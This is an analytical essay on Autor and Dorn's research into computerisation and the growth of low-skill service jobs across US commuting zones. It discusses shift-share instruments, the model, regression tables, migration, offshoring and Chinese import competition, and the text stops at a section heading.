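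Using shares from 1950 solves only part of this problem. Borusyak and colleagues point out that lagging the shares helps if it weakens their link with other causes of the outcome more than their link with exposure, but lagging alone does not make the shares valid. The 1950 shares should be free of the effects of temporary booms in the late 1970s, but they still reflect lasting features of a place, such as being a port or a state's financial centre. These features are also the most likely to keep the first stage strong after 50 years.

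Bartik (2021), in *Measuring Local Job Distress*, defends industry-mix instruments against some of this criticism. He uses one to study year-to-year changes in local employment, and argues that it is less likely to coincide with persistent trends in the supply of workers because the same industries predict high job growth in some years and low growth in others. He also argues that an instrument does not have to be perfect, only better than ordinary regression. This second argument may well apply to the 1950 instrument, but the first does not, because the predicted share is a single fixed number for each zone. The same zones count as highly exposed in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, so any other trend that favoured them would look like an effect of computers.

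Controls can narrow the comparison. For example, controlling for the 1950 manufacturing share would mean comparing zones that had equally large manufacturing sectors but different kinds of factories. This would account for the general decline of manufacturing, but not for the separate histories of textiles and steel.

*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US* is Quispe Rojas's replication project on Autor and Dorn's paper for an economics course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Repeating the original analysis can catch errors in the data or the code, but it cannot show whether the 1950 industry mix is a valid instrument. Calculating the Rotemberg weights would be more informative, because they show how much the estimate depends on each industry. Farming probably has a large weight, because it had few routine jobs and its share of employment varied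 enormously between zones in 1950. If so, the instrumented estimate depends considerably on comparing formerly agricultural places with the rest.

### Areas with similar industries

Shared industries also affect how precise the estimates are. Hartford, Connecticut, and Des Moines, Iowa, are both insurance centres. If insurers have a bad decade for a reason the regression leaves out, both cities will do worse than predicted. The regression then counts the two cities as separate evidence, even though their results partly reflect the same cause.

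Researchers commonly allow errors to be correlated among zones within a state. This accounts for a state budget crisis, but not for a shock to insurers that hits Connecticut and Iowa together. *Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2018) shows that the usual standard errors can be misleading for this reason. If they are too small, a chance result looks like a firm finding. Borusyak and colleagues report that their simulations showed the problem could be very serious in practice.

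Adão and colleagues offer a corrected formula. Borusyak and colleagues offer an equivalent regression with one observation per industry instead of one per zone, which gives exactly the same coefficient but a standard error that reflects the number of industries. What matters is the effective number:

$$\text{effective number of industries} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Here $s_k$ is industry $k$'s average share of local employment. With ten industries of equal size, the effective number is ten. If one of them employs half of all workers and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is 3.6. A study of 722 zones may therefore contain far fewer than 722 independent comparisons.

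Both corrections assume that the national shifts are as good as random, which is doubtful for the 1950 instrument. The 2024 guide recommends conventional standard errors for designs that rely on the shares. But that advice assumes that no unobserved shocks reach the zones through the same industries, and such shocks are the main worry here. It is safest to treat the published ranges for the instrumented estimates as somewhat too narrow.

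### The decades before cheap computers

If the routine share matters because of computers, it should not have predicted the growth of service jobs before computers were cheap. Autor and Dorn tested this by running the regression separately for each period from 1950. The outcome was the change per decade in the service share of non-college employment.

| Period | Coefficient on the routine share | Predicted difference for a zone with a 5-point higher routine share |
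|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | −0.133 | −0.7 points a decade |
| 1970–1980 | 0.042 | 0.2 points a decade |
| 1980–1990 | 0.083 | 0.4 points a decade |
| 1990–2000 | 0.084 | 0.4 points a decade |
| 2000–2005 | 0.354 | 1.8 points a decade |

Service jobs were not already growing faster in routine-intensive zones throughout the post-war period, so the positive coefficients after 1980 do not simply continue an old trend. This favors the computer explanation. But the coefficient for 1950–1970 is negative rather than near zero, and larger in size than those for the 1980s and 1990s, so service jobs were growing at clearly different rates in high-routine and low-routine zones well before the personal computer.

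Autor and Dorn attribute the negative coefficient to the decline of farm employment. Zones with little routine work in 1950 were often agricultural. As farm jobs disappeared, workers moved into other occupations, including services, and the service share rose fastest in the zones with the least routine work.

This explanation is plausible, and part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a farming zone has 100 workers without a college education, of whom 40 work on farms and 10 in service occupations. If 20 farm workers leave the area, the service share rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent even though the number of service jobs hasn't changed. If the explanation is right, the negative relationship should also fade as fewer farm workers remain to leave, which fits the small positive coefficient for the 1970s. A direct test would be to hold each zone's initial farm share constant and see whether the coefficient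 for 1950–1970 moves close to zero, as it should under this explanation.

Even if this explanation is right, it exposes a weakness in the method. It would mean that for twenty years the routine share mainly reflected the decline of an industry that had little to do with routine work. Another industry's decline could have had a similar effect after 1980. The 1950 instrument is particularly vulnerable to this problem because zones with a low predicted share often had many farms in 1950.

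The timing of the later changes also does not closely match the spread of computers. The coefficient rose by 0.175 between 1950–1970 and the 1970s, but by only 0.041 between the 1970s and the 1980s, when personal computers arrived. Mainframes were already in use in the 1970s, so a small positive value in that decade is consistent with an effect of computers. The jump after 2000 is harder to explain, because computing had been getting cheaper for two decades by then and the link between the routine share and purchases of personal computers was weaker in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Employers may have needed time to reorganise work around the machines. However, the early 2000s also brought a recession and a surge in Chinese imports, and temporary changes have more influence on a five-year estimate than on a ten-year one. The coefficients for the 1980s and 1990s are probably a better guide to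 the usual size of the relationship.

### Migration

The regressions measure changes in places, whose residents can change over the same period. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age residents, of whom 7,000 have jobs, and computers eliminate 500 of the jobs. If everyone stays, the employment rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent. If 400 of the people who lost their jobs move away, it falls only to 67.7 per cent. The measured decline is then less than half as large, even though the same number of residents lost their jobs. Migration can also change average pay, which rises when low-paid workers leave even if nobody gets a raise.

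New residents can also distort the figures. They raise total employment when some of them find work, but may lower the employment rate if others do not. Bartik found signs of this in annual data for 2005 to 2016 from 240 commuting zones with at least 200,000 people. The estimated effect of job growth on the employment rate was significantly larger when he used industry mix to isolate changes in employers' demand than when he used actual job growth. He suggests that migration had biased the simpler estimate.

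When people move because of computers, an instrument for exposure does not remove the effect of migration from the estimate. The estimate can correctly measure the change in a town's employment rate but poorly measure what happened to the people who lived there in 1980. People have more time to move in studies over ten-year periods than in annual studies. It helps to look at changes in population alongside changes in employment, because a town's employment rate can stay the same even if a tenth of its residents leave. Data that follow individual workers would more directly separate what happened to the town from what happened to its original residents.

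### Uncertain boundaries

The comparison also depends on drawing the boundaries of local labour markets correctly. If a zone is too small, job losses there also affect people in the neighbouring, supposedly less exposed zone, so the difference between the two understates the effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues assume in their analysis that locations are independent, and acknowledge that this ignores such spillovers.

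Bartik's evidence supports using commuting zones rather than counties. When he included changes in demand in both the county and its surrounding zone, he found large spillovers between counties in the same zone, although he could not rule out some additional effect of jobs in the home county. He also cites a study by Alan Manning and Barbara Petrongolo which suggests that labour markets may be much smaller than commuting zones. In that study, half of the effect of a change in labour demand on unemployment occurred within about 9 miles, and 90 per cent within about 19 miles. A large commuting zone may therefore contain several labour markets, and its average can hide a severe loss in one of them.

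Census data are another source of error. To protect privacy, individual records give a person's location only as an area of about 100,000 people, which can include several counties. When an area overlaps more than one county, Autor and colleagues assume that all its residents have the same probability of living in a given county, and assign them to commuting zones accordingly. Two thinly populated zones that share a census area can therefore look more alike than they are. Bartik left out zones with fewer than 200,000 people to make these assignments more accurate, but studies of all 722 zones include many small ones.

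Random errors of this sort usually pull an estimate towards zero. The 1950 instrument does not reliably correct them, because researchers build it from the same zones. Researchers also apply boundaries drawn from 1990 commuting patterns to every earlier census. If people commuted shorter distances in 1950, some of these zones contained several separate labour markets at the time.

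## The shift from routine jobs to service jobs

Between 1980 and 2005, service occupations rose from 12.9 to 19.8 per cent of the hours worked by Americans with no more than a high school education. These workers' real hourly pay in service jobs rose by about 12 per cent, considerably more than in other low-skilled occupations. If computers had only pushed clerks and machine operators into cleaning and kitchen work, the extra applicants should have held pay down. Autor and Dorn therefore built a model of how computers might increase demand for work they cannot do, such as cleaning, and tested its predictions by comparing local areas.

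### How cheap computers can raise the demand for services

The model has two products, goods and services. "Services" are low-skilled, in-person work such as haircuts and restaurant meals. "Goods" are everything else, including banking and higher education. Firms produce goods with abstract labour ($L_a$), routine labour ($L_r$) and computers ($K$):

$$Y_g = L_a^{1-\beta}\left[(\alpha_r L_r)^{\mu} + (\alpha_k K)^{\mu}\right]^{\beta/\mu}, \qquad 0 < \beta, \mu < 1$$

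Here $\beta$ is the weight of routine tasks in producing goods. (The 2003 model used the same letter for nonroutine work.) The constants $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_k$ set the productivity of routine workers and computers, and $\mu$ determines how easily firms can swap one for the other. The measure of this ease is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma_r = 1/(1-\mu)$. It is above 1 in this model, so computers are good substitutes for routine workers, though not perfect substitutes as they were in the 2003 model.

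Services require only manual labour, so $Y_s = L_m$. The price of computers, $p_k = \theta e^{-\delta t}$, falls at a steady rate $\delta$. Highly skilled workers all do abstract work, while low-skilled workers choose between routine and manual jobs. Low-skilled workers are equally good at manual work but differ in how well they do routine work, so the least able routine workers are the first to move to services.

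The outcome also depends on a second elasticity, $\sigma$, which measures how readily consumers accept more goods in place of services. If $\sigma$ is low, a household that buys a second television still wants haircuts as often as before.

As computers get cheaper, firms use more of them, and this changes both of the wages open to low-skilled workers. For a given division of workers between the two kinds of job, routine pay ($w_r$) and manual pay ($w_m$) eventually grow in proportion to powers of $K$:

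$$w_r \propto K^{\beta-\mu}, \qquad w_m \propto K^{\beta/\sigma}$$

Manual pay rises because goods become plentiful while a barber can cut no more hair than before, so people give up more goods for each haircut. Computers lower routine pay by replacing routine workers, but the growth in output also raises it by making each remaining worker's contribution more valuable. If $\mu$ is larger than $\beta$, the first effect is stronger and routine pay falls.

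Low-skilled workers move into services if manual pay grows faster than routine pay. That requires $\beta/\sigma > \beta - \mu$, which Autor and Dorn write as:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} > \frac{\beta-\mu}{\beta}$$

The condition is easiest to understand when $\beta = 1$, so that producing goods requires no abstract labour. The right-hand side is then $1-\mu$, or $1/\sigma_r$, so the condition becomes $\sigma_r > \sigma$. As computers get cheaper, workers move into services if firms can replace clerks with computers more easily than consumers can replace services with goods. If the opposite is true, cleaners move into routine jobs.

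Suppose instead that $\beta = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.5$. Doubling the stock of computers then raises routine pay by 23 per cent. With $\sigma = 1$, manual pay rises by 74 per cent and workers move into services. With $\sigma = 4$, manual pay rises by only 15 per cent and workers move out of services.

Pay for abstract work grows in proportion to $K^{\beta}$, so manual pay keeps up with it only if $\sigma$ is 1 or less. This condition is stricter than the one for workers to move into services, so if $\sigma$ is somewhat above 1, the number of service jobs can grow while the pay gap between cleaners and managers keeps widening.

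The model therefore allows polarisation but does not guarantee it. Autor and Dorn inferred which case applies from the past growth of service jobs, without estimating $\sigma$ or $\mu$. In this model, as in the 2003 model, every worker always has a job.

### Four predictions for local areas

Autor and Dorn applied the model to places by giving each region its own value of $\beta$, so that producing goods involves more routine work in some regions than in others. The price of computers falls equally everywhere. Regions can trade goods at no cost, but a restaurant meal or a haircut has to come from someone nearby. Highly skilled workers can move between regions, while low-skilled workers stay where they are.

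As computers get cheaper, areas that began with more routine work should see:

1. more adoption of computers and a larger loss of routine jobs;
2. a larger shift of low-skilled workers from routine jobs into service jobs;
3. faster pay growth in both abstract and manual work;
4. larger net inflows of highly skilled workers.

The third prediction concerns wages in dollars, not adjusted for local prices. If graduates earn more in one area, other graduates move there and push up the cost of living until moving no longer makes them better off. On the fourth prediction, Autor and Dorn expected that low-skilled workers would also move to routine-intensive areas if they could move in the model.

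### Results for the 722 commuting zones

Firms in routine-intensive areas bought more personal computers, and routine jobs there declined faster. For each additional percentage point of routine employment share an area started with, that share fell by about 0.25 points more per decade (coefficient −0.254, standard error 0.023). The 80th percentile area started with a routine share 7.1 percentage points above that of the 20th percentile area, so its share fell by 1.8 points more per decade. The decline was steeper among workers with no college education (coefficient −0.295) than among those with at least a year of college (−0.153).

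The end of temporary booms could explain some of this decline, but Autor and Dorn found similar results when they used the 1950 instrument.

To test the second prediction, they related each area's routine share in 1980 to the change over the next 25 years in its service share, measured as before among workers without a college education. The best-fitting line was:

$$\text{change in service share} = -0.043 + 0.336 \times \text{routine share in 1980}$$

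For the 20th percentile area, with a routine share of 0.294, the predicted change is $-0.043 + 0.336 \times 0.294 = 0.056$, or 5.6 percentage points. For the 80th percentile area, with a share of 0.365, it is $-0.043 + 0.336 \times 0.365 = 0.080$, or 8.0 points, which is about 2.4 points higher.

Autor and Dorn put this gap at 3.2 points, which does not follow from their figures. Their coefficient of 0.336 and the 7.1-point difference between the two areas' routine shares imply a gap of about 2.4 points. A gap of 3.2 points would require a difference of 9.5 points. The lower estimate is also closer to the gap in their regressions with the fullest controls, which is 0.8 to 1.1 points a decade, or about 2.0 to 2.6 points over 25 years.

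The routine share alone accounts for 27 per cent of the variation between areas, which is a fairly strong link for a single starting characteristic. The link also holds among the 64 largest zones, where the slope is steeper, at about 0.50. Large zones with low routine shares include Orlando, which specialises in tourism, and Houston, with its construction and mining. However, the line predicts substantial growth even in the area at the 20th percentile, so most of the national rise in service work occurred in more and less exposed places alike. The comparison cannot show what caused that shared rise.

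Autor and Dorn also split service occupations into nine groups. Using the 1950 instrument without the extra controls, they found a coefficient of 0.192 for all service jobs. Food service accounted for 0.073 of this and building cleaning and gardening for 0.051, together nearly two-thirds of the total. Health support, which includes nursing aides, contributed only 0.003, although it had grown from 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of non-college employment. Its growth therefore seems to have had little to do with local routine employment, and an ageing population is a more likely cause.

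### Different changes for men and women

The table below shows which occupations gained and lost in routine-intensive areas. The first three columns give the coefficient on the routine share, where the outcome is the change per decade in each occupation group's share of non-college employment. The last column covers growth in hourly pay from 1980 to 2005. Italics mark figures whose plausible range includes zero.

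| Occupation group | Employment, all | Employment, men | Employment, women | Pay, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service occupations | 0.192 | 0.210 | 0.253 | 0.381 |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining, farming | 0.248 | 0.246 | *0.002* | *0.023* |
| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance, public safety | *0.028* | *−0.043* | 0.117 | 0.433 |
| Clerical and retail sales | −0.277 | *−0.055* | −0.431 | 0.337 |
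| Precision production and craft | −0.085 | −0.145 | −0.028 | *−0.078* |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −0.107 | −0.213 | *0.087* | −0.388 |

The largest change was in women's clerical and sales work. The share of non-college women working in these jobs fell by about 3.1 points more per decade in the 80th percentile area than in the 20th (coefficient −0.431). The share in service occupations rose by 1.8 points more, and the share in managerial, professional and technical jobs by 0.8 points more, so the alternative to office work was sometimes a better job.

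Men's losses were mainly in factories. The share of men in machine operation and assembly fell by 1.5 percentage points more per decade in the more exposed area, and the share in precision production and craft fell by 1.0 point more. Men gained about as much in transport, construction and similar manual work as in services.

For men and women together, the gain in those manual jobs was larger than the gain in services, at 0.248 against 0.192. The paper describes the shift towards other nonroutine jobs as less pronounced, which is true of managerial and professional work but not of this group. The result still fits the task account, since driving a lorry and repairing a roof were hard to program. But the group also includes farming and mining, which are concentrated in areas with little routine work. If employment in those two industries declined, the group's share would have fallen most in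 those areas, and this alone would produce a positive coefficient. The evidence that routine jobs were lost is therefore stronger than the evidence that service jobs were their main replacement.

None of these figures track individual workers. A bank might stop hiring typists but keep its current ones until they retire, and young people who would once have become typists might take restaurant jobs instead. The share of local workers in service jobs would then rise without anyone moving from an office job to a service job.

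### Pay in service, factory and clerical jobs

Autor and Dorn compared pay growth within each occupation group, using records on 5.4 million non-college workers from the 1980 census and the 2005 American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. They adjusted for education, work experience and other personal characteristics. Pay in service occupations grew by about 3 log points more in the 80th percentile area than in the 20th (for small changes, a log point is about 1 per cent). This is modest beside the national rise of 11 log points over the 25 years, but it supports the idea that demand for service work rose. If displaced workers had only added to the supply, pay should have grown more slowly in exposed areas.

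Machine operators' pay grew by nearly 3 log points less in the more exposed area. Nationally, their pay rose by only about 2 log points over the whole period, so exposed areas had little or no growth. The differences between areas are approximate because they are calculated from a 7.1-point gap in actual routine shares, while the regressions, according to the notes to the wage table, used shares predicted from 1950 industries.

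Clerical and sales pay moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. These occupations lost the most employment in routine-intensive areas, but their pay grew about 2.4 log points more there than elsewhere, nearly as much as service pay. Falling demand for a kind of work should normally reduce both employment and pay. Autor and Dorn acknowledge that the clerical figures give no conclusive evidence of falling demand and that this "weakens our wage results overall".

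Their proposed explanation is selection. Suppose an area has ten typists who earn \$10 an hour and ten office administrators who earn \$16, for an average of \$13. If computers replace six typists and nobody else's pay changes, the average for the remaining workers is \$14.29, about 10 per cent higher.

Some evidence supports this. Occupations that gained employment also tended to gain in pay, but among clerical and sales occupations the relationship was negative. The work itself also seems to have changed. The Department of Labor's 1976 career handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

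The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The regressions control for education and experience, so the clerks who remained would have to differ in ways the census does not record. Similar selection should also have raised the average pay of the remaining machine operators, yet their pay lagged. Autor and Dorn say they could not test the idea fully because no consistent data exist on how tasks changed within occupations.

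Local living costs may also have affected pay. Autor and Dorn adjusted pay only for national prices. If rents rose faster in office cities such as New York and San Francisco, employers there may have had to pay both clerks and cleaners more. This could explain why clerical and service pay rose together and why factory pay did not, since a factory in an expensive city has to compete with factories elsewhere. In that case, service workers may not have been better off despite their higher pay.

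### Graduates and high-school dropouts

Routine-intensive areas also became more divided by education. With the 1950 instrument, the coefficient on the routine share was 0.484 for the change per decade in the share of workers who were college graduates and 0.279 for the share who had not finished high school. It was −0.507 for those with only a high school diploma and −0.257 for those with some college. The change per decade in the share of graduates was 3.4 percentage points higher in the 80th percentile area than in the 20th percentile area, and the change in the share who had not finished high school was 2.0 points higher.

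To see whether migration contributed, Autor and Dorn compared workers who had lived outside the state five years earlier with the rest of the workforce. In routine-intensive areas, the newcomers were especially likely to be graduates (coefficient 0.560, standard error 0.161). The coefficient for dropouts was 0.228, with a standard error of 0.148. Its plausible range, about −0.07 to 0.52, includes zero, so the data are consistent with an inflow of dropouts but do not establish one.

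This comparison also shows only who the newcomers were, not how many people arrived or left. The fourth prediction is about net inflows, but an area could attract well-educated newcomers while losing population overall.

### Offshoring

Companies can also replace clerks by sending their work abroad. Many routine tasks are easy to offshore because they don't require contact with customers or a particular location, while waiters and security guards have to be on site. Offshoring could therefore produce the same shift from routine to service jobs as computers.

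National accounts do not record offshored tasks, so Autor and Dorn measured how easily a job could move abroad. They scored each occupation on how much it required face-to-face contact or work at a specific site, then averaged the scores for each area. Clothing-press operators and clerks who process financial records were among the easiest to offshore, and dentists and firefighters were among the hardest. Areas whose jobs were easier to offshore also tended to have a larger share of routine jobs, with a correlation of 0.66.

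On its own, offshorability had a small positive relationship with the growth of service jobs, but it was not statistically significant. When the regression also included the routine share, the relationship turned negative and was still not significant. The routine share remained a strong predictor.

This makes offshoring unlikely to be the main explanation, but it does not rule out a sizeable contribution. The offshorability score measures the work companies could have sent abroad, not the work they did send. When a regression includes two related measures, the more accurate one tends to pick up some of the other's effect. Autor and Dorn also mention an exception in other research, by the economists Sergio Firpo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux, who estimated that offshoring contributed to wage polarisation among American men between 2003 and 2009.

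### Household spending on services

Service jobs may also have grown because graduates had more money and less time. Richer households eat out more and hire more cleaners. Higher pay may also encourage graduates to work longer hours and buy services they once provided for themselves. Economists including Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa have argued for this second effect.

Autor and Dorn found that top pay and graduates' hours both rose faster in routine-intensive areas. Weekly pay at the 90th percentile grew by 9 log points more per decade in the area at the 80th percentile of routine share than in the area at the 20th, and graduates' annual hours grew by 16 more. But neither change predicted the growth of service jobs in the expected way. Service job growth was almost unrelated to growth in top pay, and it was slower where graduates' hours rose most. Adding these variables and the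 offshorability index in turn left the coefficient on the routine share between 0.16 and 0.22, close to the original 0.192.

The negative result for hours is hard to reconcile with the household explanation. If cheap childcare and cleaning let graduates work longer, service jobs and graduates' hours should rise together even when graduates' demand did not create the jobs. That would bias the test in favour of the household explanation, but the test still did not support it. In two other tests, service jobs did not grow faster in areas that started with larger shares of women in paid work or of elderly people, but they did grow faster in areas where those shares increased.

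Household demand and computers partly overlap as explanations for the growth in service jobs. In Autor and Dorn's model, service jobs grow because people with more goods want more services. If computers raise a manager's pay and the manager then hires a cleaner, computers have caused service work to grow without any clerk having to lose a job.

Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Polarization*, developed this idea into a full alternative explanation. They compared 218 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2008 and found that high-skilled and low-skilled occupations both grew faster relative to middle-skilled ones in larger cities than in smaller ones. They argue that new technology raised the productivity of skilled workers most in large cities, and that these workers spent more time in paid work and bought more services. Firms that employed them also needed more low-skilled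 staff, as when a new law office hires receptionists and security guards.

Cerina and colleagues then built a model of one large and one small city and chose its parameters to match the changes in the data. When the cities differed only in how much technology favoured skilled workers, the model produced 80 per cent of the original difference in the growth of the high-skilled share, but only 33 per cent of the difference for low-skilled workers. The second figure was 26 per cent when the model left out firms' extra need for low-skilled staff. These figures measure only the effect of the difference in technology, not the whole effect of skilled workers' demand for services. The researchers conclude that the low-skilled share grew faster in large cities mainly because skilled workers there demanded so many services, and to a smaller extent because firms needed low-skilled staff to work alongside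 them.

The two accounts also differ on who took the service jobs. In Autor and Dorn's account, routine workers switch to service jobs in the same area. Cerina and colleagues treat each worker's skill group as fixed, so in their model the low-skilled share of a large city rises because low-skilled people move there. Autor and Dorn's weak evidence on dropouts among newcomers gives this migration explanation little support. Their main results were also similar when they analysed zones above and below 250,000 people separately, so the pattern is not limited to big cities. Cerina and colleagues note that direct evidence that workers switched occupations would require data on their job histories.

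### Did service jobs grow too late?

Hunt and Nunn argue that service jobs grew too late for computers to be the cause. In their annual data, the share of all workers in service occupations did rise in the early 1980s, but it did not grow again until about 2001.

The timing of the local results answers part of this criticism. The new occupation codes of 2000 affect Autor and Dorn's comparison of 1990 with 2000 but not their comparison of 1980 with 1990. In the 1980s, the coefficient on the routine share was 0.083 (standard error 0.028), so service work was already growing faster in routine-intensive areas before the new codes could distort the figures. The estimate for the 1990s is almost the same, but its standard error is 0.045, so the plausible range just includes zero. The relationship was strongest after 2000, when Hunt and Nunn also find growth nationally.

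Hunt and Nunn also measure service jobs as a share of all employment, while Autor and Dorn measure them as a share of non-college employment. Suppose that 60 of an area's 100 workers have no college education and 9 of those 60 work in services, a share of 15 per cent. A generation later, only 40 of the 100 have no college education and 8 of them work in services. The share among non-college workers has risen to 20 per cent, although the number in services has fallen from 9 to 8.

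Hunt and Nunn find in national data that non-college workers in low-wage occupations fell as a share of all employment but rose as a share of non-college employment. Autor and Dorn's result is therefore best understood as a change in the work available to people without a college education. It does not show that a growing share of the whole workforce ended up in low-paid jobs.

Even if the share of workers in low-paid occupations grew, the share of workers earning low pay would not necessarily grow. Hunt and Nunn followed the group of occupations with the lowest average wages, leaving out nursing aides. In the early 1970s, almost 70 per cent of workers in that group earned less than \$11.71 an hour in 2018 prices. By 2018, only about half did.

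Other critics date polarisation differently. *Timing matters*, a post from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, says there was no polarisation in the 2000s, yet most of the growth in low-wage occupations that Hunt and Nunn accept happened in that decade. Because of these disagreements, the national timing is weak evidence for or against computers as a cause. The local comparison for the 1980s is better evidence because it avoids the 2000 code change and covers the decade when personal computers first reached most offices.

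## Whether exposed areas lost jobs overall

Autor and Dorn's results on the mix of occupations cannot show whether exposed areas lost jobs overall, because the share of workers in service occupations can rise even when no service jobs are added. The employment rate is a better measure because it also counts people who don't work.

*Untangling Trade and Technology*, by Autor and colleagues, compares the effects of computers and Chinese imports on the employment rate. It appeared as a working paper in 2013 and as a journal article in 2015. The working paper's abstract gives the period as 1990 to 2007 and the article's gives it as 1980 to 2007, but the main estimates in both versions cover 1990 to 2007 and are almost identical. Both versions go back to 1980 only in their decade-by-decade results.

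### Exposure to Chinese imports

Chinese goods rose from less than 0.2 per cent of American spending on goods in 1987 to 4.8 per cent in 2007. To measure how much of this competition each area faced, the economists divided the growth in imports among areas according to where each industry's workers were:

$$\Delta IPW_{jt} = \sum_i \frac{L_{ijt}}{L_{it}} \times \frac{\Delta M_{it}}{L_{jt}}$$

Here $\Delta M_{it}$ is the growth in imports from China in industry $i$, $L_{ijt}/L_{it}$ is area $j$'s share of that industry's American workers, and $L_{jt}$ is the total number of workers in the area. If imports of Chinese furniture rise by \$10 billion and an area has 1 per cent of the country's furniture workers, the formula assigns \$100 million of imports to that area. If the area has 50,000 workers in total, its exposure rises by \$2,000 per worker. Between 2000 and 2007 the actual increase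 was \$3,490 per worker in Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, and \$490 in New Orleans.

A boom in American demand for furniture could raise both imports and employment in furniture towns, which would hide the jobs lost to imports. The economists therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries as an instrument. Demand in those countries should depend little on an American boom, so the instrument mainly reflects China's growing ability to make and sell the goods. For the routine employment share, they used the 1950 instrument described earlier.

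Areas with much routine work were mostly not the ones that competed with China. The population-weighted correlation between the two kinds of exposure was −0.02 for 1990–2000 and 0.01 for 2000–2007, in both versions of the study. The areas most exposed to China made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, and many were in southern states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Routine-intensive areas included many large cities with many office jobs.

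Without population weights, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.31, because many thinly populated rural areas had little exposure of either kind. The regressions weight areas by population, so the weighted correlations, which are near zero, are the relevant ones. They make it unlikely that an estimated effect of computers after 1990 is really an effect of Chinese imports. That possibility was one of the main doubts about using old industry shares to measure exposure to computers.

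### The change in the employment rate

Autor and colleagues put both kinds of exposure into the same regression. They held constant each area's census division, its initial shares of manufacturing workers, college-educated people and immigrants, and women's initial employment rate. An extra \$1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the employment rate by 0.83 percentage points over a decade (standard error 0.22). An extra percentage point of routine employment share reduced it by 0.21 points (standard error 0.25). These figures are the same in both versions of the study.

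The two coefficients are in different units, so they are easier to compare using a typical gap between areas. The gap in routine share between the 75th and 25th percentile areas averaged 3.65 points, so the estimated loss in the more exposed area is 0.21 × 3.65, or about 0.8 points a decade. For Chinese imports, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentile areas averaged about \$1,100 per worker a decade, which gives an estimated loss of about 0.9 points.

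The two estimates are therefore almost the same size, but one is much less precise. For imports, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a loss of 0.4 points. For the routine share, the calculation is:

$$(-0.21 \pm 1.96 \times 0.25) \times 3.65 \approx -2.6 \text{ to } +1.0$$

In an area with 100,000 working-age people, the central estimate is about 800 fewer people in work after a decade than in the less exposed area. The interval runs from about 2,600 fewer to 1,000 more.

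In their 2015 article, Autor and colleagues did not detect a net job loss from computers, but their estimate is too imprecise to support their description of the effect of routine specialisation on total employment as "largely neutral". The regression could distinguish a loss from zero only if it reached about 1.8 points a decade, about twice the estimated loss from Chinese imports. The study could therefore easily have missed a loss from computers as large as the one it found from trade. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the usual standard errors can be too small when areas share the same industries.

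Other versions of the regression give different estimates, but none rules out a loss. When the economists left out Chinese imports, the coefficient on the routine share was −0.05 (standard error 0.22), which implies a loss of 0.2 points across the gap. An ordinary regression without instruments gave a coefficient of −0.17 with a smaller standard error of 0.09, so the interval for the gap runs from a loss of about 1.3 points to almost zero. If this regression is reliable, a modest loss is more likely than no loss. But temporary local booms may bias it, so its greater precision does not settle whether exposed areas lost jobs.

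More Chinese imports came with higher unemployment and a larger share of people outside the labour force (neither working nor looking for work). The rise in that share accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in employment. The routine share had almost no relationship with unemployment (a coefficient of −0.01). Its coefficient for the share of people outside the labour force was 0.21, which matches the estimated fall in employment but is also imprecise.

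These figures compare the start and end of seven- or ten-year periods. Someone who lost a job in 1992 and found another in 1994 would not affect the comparison, and someone who searched for two years and gave up would count as outside the labour force. Unemployment could therefore have been high in between even if it changed little over the decade.

### Women, older workers and education

The table below shows how the routine share affected different groups between 1990 and 2007. Each figure is the change per decade, in percentage points of the group's working-age population, for one extra point of routine share. Italics mark figures whose plausible range includes zero. The figures are the same in both versions of the study.

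| Group | All jobs | Routine jobs | Abstract jobs | Manual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | *−0.21* | −0.36 | *0.15* | *0.01* |
| Men | *0.10* | −0.32 | 0.35 | *0.07* |
| Women | −0.49 | −0.44 | *−0.05* | *0.00* |
| No college | *−0.34* | −0.37 | *−0.05* | *0.09* |
| At least a year of college | *−0.29* | −0.32 | *0.09* | *−0.06* |
| Aged 16–39 | *−0.10* | −0.37 | 0.32 | *−0.05* |
| Aged 40–64 | *−0.42* | −0.43 | *−0.11* | *0.12* |

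The loss was clearest among women, whose employment rate fell by about 1.8 points more per decade in the area at the 75th percentile than in the area at the 25th, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.2 points. The share of women outside the labour force rose by almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.46 and a standard error of 0.15. This fits the earlier evidence that clerical and sales jobs, which employed many women, declined most in routine-intensive areas.

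The evidence that women lost more jobs than men is weaker than the evidence that women lost jobs. The estimate for men is slightly positive, but its standard error of 0.33 is so large that men may also have lost a considerable number of jobs. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.59 between them would have a standard error of about 0.39, and its plausible range would include zero. But both estimates come from the same areas, and if some errors affected men and women alike, the standard error of the difference would be smaller.

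The evidence on age is similar but weaker. The estimated loss was 0.42 for people aged 40 to 64 and 0.10 for younger people, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. However, the share of older people outside the labour force rose, with a coefficient of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.20.

Technology's effect on employment differed little by education. In the 2015 article by Autor and colleagues, the coefficient of −0.34 for people without a college education implies a loss of 1.2 points a decade across the usual gap, with a range that extends to a loss of 3.5 points, although the article describes this group's losses as small. The estimate for people with some college was almost as large. Chinese imports had a much more unequal effect, with a loss of 1.21 points per \$1,000 for people without college and 0.53 points for those with at least a year of it.

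The estimated loss was also larger within each education group than for everyone together. This may be due to sampling error or to a change in who lived in the area. Suppose half of an area's residents have been to college, and 80 per cent of them work, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. The overall employment rate is then 70 per cent. If both groups' rates fall by one percentage point while the college-educated share rises to 55 per cent, the overall rate is still 70 per cent. The share of graduates did grow faster in routine-intensive areas, so their overall employment rates may understate the losses among people with a given education.

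### Did other jobs replace routine jobs?
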